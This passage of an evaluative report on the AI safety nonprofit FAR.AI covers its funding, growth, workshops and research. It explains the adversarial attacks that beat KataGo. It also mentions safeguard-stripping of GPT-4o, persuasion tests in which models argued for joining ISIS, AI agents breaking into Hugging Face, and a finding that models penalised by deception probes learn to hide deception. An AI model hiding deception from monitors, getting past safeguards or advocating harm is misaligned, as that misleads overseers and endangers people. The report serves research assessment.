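These add up to about $4.8 million, a tenth of what Open Philanthropy awarded for FAR.AI's own activities. The list is incomplete, but the missing amounts would have to be very large to change that proportion much. Smaller funders still have some value beyond their money, because they judge FAR.AI separately. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that twelve evaluators took part in Tallinn's 2025 round. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, the evaluators' opinion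 could help FAR.AI persuade others, but gifts the size of their funders' past ones would not replace $9.6 million a year.

FAR.AI has been more careful about depending on AI companies than on philanthropic donors. Its cap on AI company funding, 10% of revenue, also covers charities acting on a company's behalf, according to *We are committed to transparency*, but the policy doesn't limit how much can come from one philanthropic donor. Such a limit would have forced FAR.AI to turn down most of the September grant, which is probably why there isn't one. Coefficient Giving also has less of an obvious reason than an AI company to want a flattering safety test.

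That last point may weaken. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, predicted that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public as planned. Stan's example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

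Like Redwood, FAR.AI tests companies' models and gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. The grants in the table predate any such windfall, so the concern is what will replace them when the September grant ends, probably in 2028. New donors with AI fortunes could make FAR.AI less dependent on Coefficient Giving. But many would own shares in the companies FAR.AI evaluates, and a fall in those share prices could reduce all their donations at once.

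## How FAR.AI grew and what it produced

FAR.AI had six full-time equivalents (FTEs, which count two half-time workers as one) when it announced itself in July 2022. By December 2023 it had 11.5, according to *What's New at FAR.AI*: two executive, five technical, three operations and 1.5 communications FTEs. Most later figures count people instead, so they may be slightly higher than FTE figures would be.

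| Date | Whole team | Technical or research staff |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 6 FTE | – |
| December 2023 | 11.5 FTE | 5 |
| 2024 | 22 employees during the year | – |
| October 2025 | More than 25 | – |
| January 2026 | – | 15 |
| July 2026 | 43 | 20 |

The 2024 figure comes from a tax return and includes people who worked for only part of the year. The October 2025 figure comes from a job advertisement, *People Operations Generalist*, and the July 2026 figures come from counting the names on the team page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*.

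In January 2026 FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the next year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. At a steady pace it would have had about 23 by late July, but it had at most 20, because the technical staff listed on its team page included a policy researcher and a project manager. FAR.AI was behind schedule but could still catch up if it added at least 11 more researchers by January 2027, about twice as many as it had added in the previous six months.

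### Income and spending

Siviq, a website that republishes US tax data, has FAR.AI's figures up to 2024, the latest year for which *We are committed to transparency* includes a tax return.

| Year | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,507,686 | About $14,000 |
| 2023 | $8,076,314 | $2,800,898 |
| 2024 | $24,293,765 | $8,602,996 |

The 2022 spending figure is that year's revenue minus what the charity had left at year's end. It is very small because FAR.AI only became an independent charity that October.

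FAR.AI's 2024 revenue probably includes the $12 million from Open Philanthropy for regranting. Without that, revenue would have been about $12.3 million, still about 50% more than in 2023.

FAR.AI spent $2,956,925 on research in 2024, or 34% of its total spending. It also spent $1,957,949 on events, $1,142,509 on the FAR Labs office, and $1,085,613 on management and general costs. It regranted the remaining $1,460,000 to one organisation in Europe. This was probably ETH Zurich, since Florian Tramèr, who works there, is the only European among the four recipients FAR.AI names.

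FAR.AI also built up reserves, and at the end of 2023 it had $5.3 million free of donor restrictions, enough for nearly two years of spending at that year's rate. Yet that December it said the funding it had secured would let it comfortably add only one or two technical staff, although it wanted up to five. A new employee is a cost for several years, so a charity with large reserves can still hesitate to hire.

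### Papers, desks and workshops

FAR.AI counted 13 papers by December 2023 and 12 more in 2024, according to *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024). *Research Engineer*, a job advertisement circulating in May 2026, gives a total above 40. These counts include work FAR.AI did with others. Its best-known paper, on the game of Go, has eleven authors, only five of whom listed FAR.AI as an affiliation.

FAR Labs opened in March 2023 and had about 40 members by that December. It had 40 to 50 members in 2024 and 40 in May 2026. Membership has hardly grown, perhaps because the office is full. In 2024 FAR Labs cost between $23,000 and $29,000 per member. A desk alone cost less than that, because the office also runs weekly seminars and residencies and hosted visitors, who worked there for more than 1,000 days in total that year.

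The workshops grew more in number than in size. Tan (2024) reported in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* that 149 people attended the New Orleans Alignment Workshop in December 2023. FAR.AI held two workshops in 2024, in Vienna and the San Francisco Bay Area. More than 200 people came to the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* in March 2026, and nearly 200 came to Seoul in July, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). There are now specialised meetings too. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes one, held in May 2026 for over 100 people, on how outsiders can verify facts about an AI system without full access to it.

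Attendance is a weak measure of field-building. Many of the New Orleans guests already worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or AI safety nonprofits. A more useful measure for a funder would be how many of the others later took up safety research.

### The attack on KataGo

FAR.AI's best-known result is that a program that plays Go badly can beat one that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

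KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained a new neural network, the adversary, by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random settings and trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers had to be able to run KataGo but didn't need to see its internal settings. Because the untrained adversary would lose every game to the full KataGo, they began with an early, weaker version and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary was winning often enough. Later they also let KataGo search more positions before each move.

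The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. To win, it left a few stones scattered in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed its turn as if it had already won. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and the scoring rules gave KataGo no points for the territory containing those stones.

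*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes praise for the attack as "a good use of fund" and an objection that KataGo basically plays by the rules humans use and would have won under them. The objection is fair for the first attack. Wang and colleagues reply that they used the computer rules KataGo had been trained and configured to play by. Their better answer was a second attack that doesn't depend on the scoring rules.

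They barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, after which the first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a new adversary against this protected version, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo often rates its chance of winning above 99% until one move before the capture. With KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, well above the level needed to beat the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version and 95.7% of 1,052 against the protected one. Even at 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, it won 72% of 50 games.

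The adversary loses to amateurs, but people can learn its method. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

The result matters because many people would expect a system this strong to be reliable. Go should be an easy case because KataGo is superhuman by a wide margin, the attacker can only make legal moves, and KataGo trained only against an opponent that was trying to win. If skill doesn't make a system reliable in Go, it is risky to assume that it will in, say, a self-driving car.

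### How the defences fared

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. This stopped the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two of their own by training new adversaries.

For one defence, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, over nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was the source of the blind spot, but ring attacks beat the transformer too.

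| Version of KataGo | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on more attacks | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After the nine-round arms race | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After the nine-round arms race | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |

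The new "gift" attack gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating the board stops it from taking one back.

The defences helped somewhat, since the adversaries' win rates at high search are well below the original 97%. But attacking still took much less computing power than defending. The separately trained adversary in the last row used less than 5% as much as the version it beat. KataGo also seems to learn each ring it is shown but not the general idea, which a human beginner picks up quickly.

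It is uncertain how far this result applies to other AI systems. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because a program that only plays against itself may never discover certain mistakes. If they are right, the result is weaker evidence about systems that learn in other ways.

At the Seoul workshop, Pelrine said that closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, had become substantially harder to jailbreak over the past year, and that the remaining work was more about engineering and adoption than scientific breakthroughs. FAR.AI's testers now rarely break through every safeguard on the leading closed models, but they often break through all but one, so a single new technique could defeat the whole system. Models with downloadable weights are still easy to break.

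### Testing whether models will try to persuade

FAR.AI's later work on evaluation deals with language models directly. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would try to persuade someone of something harmful, whereas most studies of AI persuasion measure whether people change their minds. Attempts matter because one that fails with one person may work on another, and a model can easily make many of them.

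The researchers wrote 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts. In each test, they told one model to persuade a user of a statement. A second model played the user, who strongly disagreed at first, with a belief in the statement of between 0 and 20 out of 100. A third model read the conversation and judged whether the persuader's latest message was an attempt to persuade. A separate check identified refusals. People who labelled messages by hand largely agreed with the third model's judgements.

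Many of the models, both open and closed, often argued for harmful things, and jailbreaking made them do so more often. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade a user to join ISIS. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini presented random attacks on pedestrians as a "wake-up call" for society. Models that always refuse to help directly with such acts would still argue for them, so their safety training had apparently covered practical assistance better than advocacy.

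The test is simple, and the models in it were following an explicit order, which Kowal and colleagues acknowledge is different from manipulating people for their own ends. The user was simulated, so the results don't show that the models would convince a real person. The models are also well over a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. The most useful part of the study is its method, which can be rerun on each new model.

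### What the grants can be credited with

Open Philanthropy's first general support grant almost certainly did not pay for the discovery of KataGo's weakness. Wang and colleagues released their first preprint in November 2022, and the grant's award date is December. The ring attack must also have existed by mid-December, when Wu began training against it. The new charity spent only about $14,000 in 2022. The paper's acknowledgements list only one funder, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center at the Broad Institute, which supported Wang.

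The grant may have helped with later parts of the paper. The final version includes an attack on a KataGo network from May 2023, which took the equivalent of a further 1,155 days on a single graphics processor. By then FAR.AI had Open Philanthropy's $625,000, but it also had money from Jaan Tallinn and others.

Tseng and colleagues' follow-up is a better candidate, because it appeared in June 2024, after all three general support grants. The first two grants came to $1,085,000, or 11% of FAR.AI's revenue for 2022 and 2023. If credit is divided by share of income, Open Philanthropy's general support would get 11% of the credit for what FAR.AI did with that revenue.

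Without the $1,085,000 in grants, FAR.AI would still have had about $4.3 million in unrestricted funds at the end of 2023 if it had spent the same amount. That would have more than covered the Go follow-up, so the project would probably have gone ahead. FAR.AI was cautious about hiring even with the grants, so without them it might have hired one or two fewer people. The general support probably made FAR.AI somewhat larger and more financially secure, but no particular paper can be attributed to it. The grants' effect could be larger than this estimate if Open Philanthropy's backing encouraged other funders to give.

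The $100,000 earmarked for Alex Tamkin's project almost certainly paid for the work on "codebook features", one of FAR.AI's 2023 results. This method, by Tamkin and Mohammad Taufeeque, makes a network build its internal states from a limited set of discrete codes, which are easier to interpret. The team's growth from just over 25 people in October 2025 to 43 the following July fits the purpose and timing of the September 2025 grant, which was partly for research staff.

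### FAR.AI as an incubator

Robustness is the agenda that FAR.AI most clearly scaled up from those it was trying in 2023. The Go attack led to the work on defences, then to studies of whether larger language models are harder to attack and to a method that stripped the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-4o. FAR.AI's regranting has also gone mostly to robustness.

Model evaluation also grew, but some of its early projects did not. The search for inverse scaling turned up few examples, and other researchers found that performance on many of them recovered in still larger models, so stopping there would have been sensible. Value alignment, one of the three main areas in 2023, is missing from the highlights of 2024 and from FAR.AI's current description of itself as "an AI security research and adoption non-profit". FAR.AI seems to have let it shrink without announcing a decision, so outsiders can't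 tell whether the ideas failed or the people working on them left. Because FAR.AI is an incubator meant to drop weak agendas, it would be easier to judge if it published a list of the ones it dropped.

The Safe AI Forum is the clearest case of a project that outgrew FAR.AI. It runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which are meetings of senior scientists from China and the West. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, FAR.AI helped organise the first dialogue in 2023 with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who went on to found the forum. FAR.AI then acted as the forum's fiscal sponsor, as Players Philanthropy Fund had done for FAR.AI. McGurk was on FAR.AI's payroll in 2024, so FAR.AI's staff and spending figures for that year include some of the forum's.

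The forum began to separate from FAR.AI in late 2024, and *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* announced in May 2025 that the separation was complete. Gleave joined the forum's board in a personal capacity. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants to the forum of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues. Packard had given FAR.AI $300,000 in 2024, according to Grantable, and the matching amount and funding area suggest that this was also for the dialogues. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the forum totalling $1,167,513, according to Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum*.

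The forum is a success, but it is a programme of international meetings rather than the kind of research agenda FAR.AI had described. FAR.AI has mostly kept its research in-house, which is consistent with its plan to scale up the best agendas itself. Incubation may no longer be the right measure of FAR.AI's success, now that it puts more weight on getting research adopted.

### How outsiders have judged the work

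Wu confirmed both weaknesses in his own Go program, and Go players have used the ring attack against several others. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted the Go paper in 2023. In 2026 it gave an honourable mention to another FAR.AI project, led by Chris Cundy, on catching deception with probes that read a model's internal states. Cundy found that penalising a model heavily whenever the probe detects deception mostly teaches it to hide the deception, though at some settings the penalty made the model more honest.

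FAR.AI also says that it tests models for OpenAI before release and runs evaluations for the EU AI Office. Both presumably think its work is competent, but being hired by a client is weaker evidence of that than a replicated result, especially when confidentiality agreements keep much of the work private.

All of these judgements are about single papers or contracts. Nobody seems to have published an independent review of FAR.AI as a whole, one that asks whether its workshops bring people into the field or whether its research is good value compared with that of similar groups. Open Philanthropy probably looked into both questions before making its largest grant to FAR.AI, but it has not published its findings.
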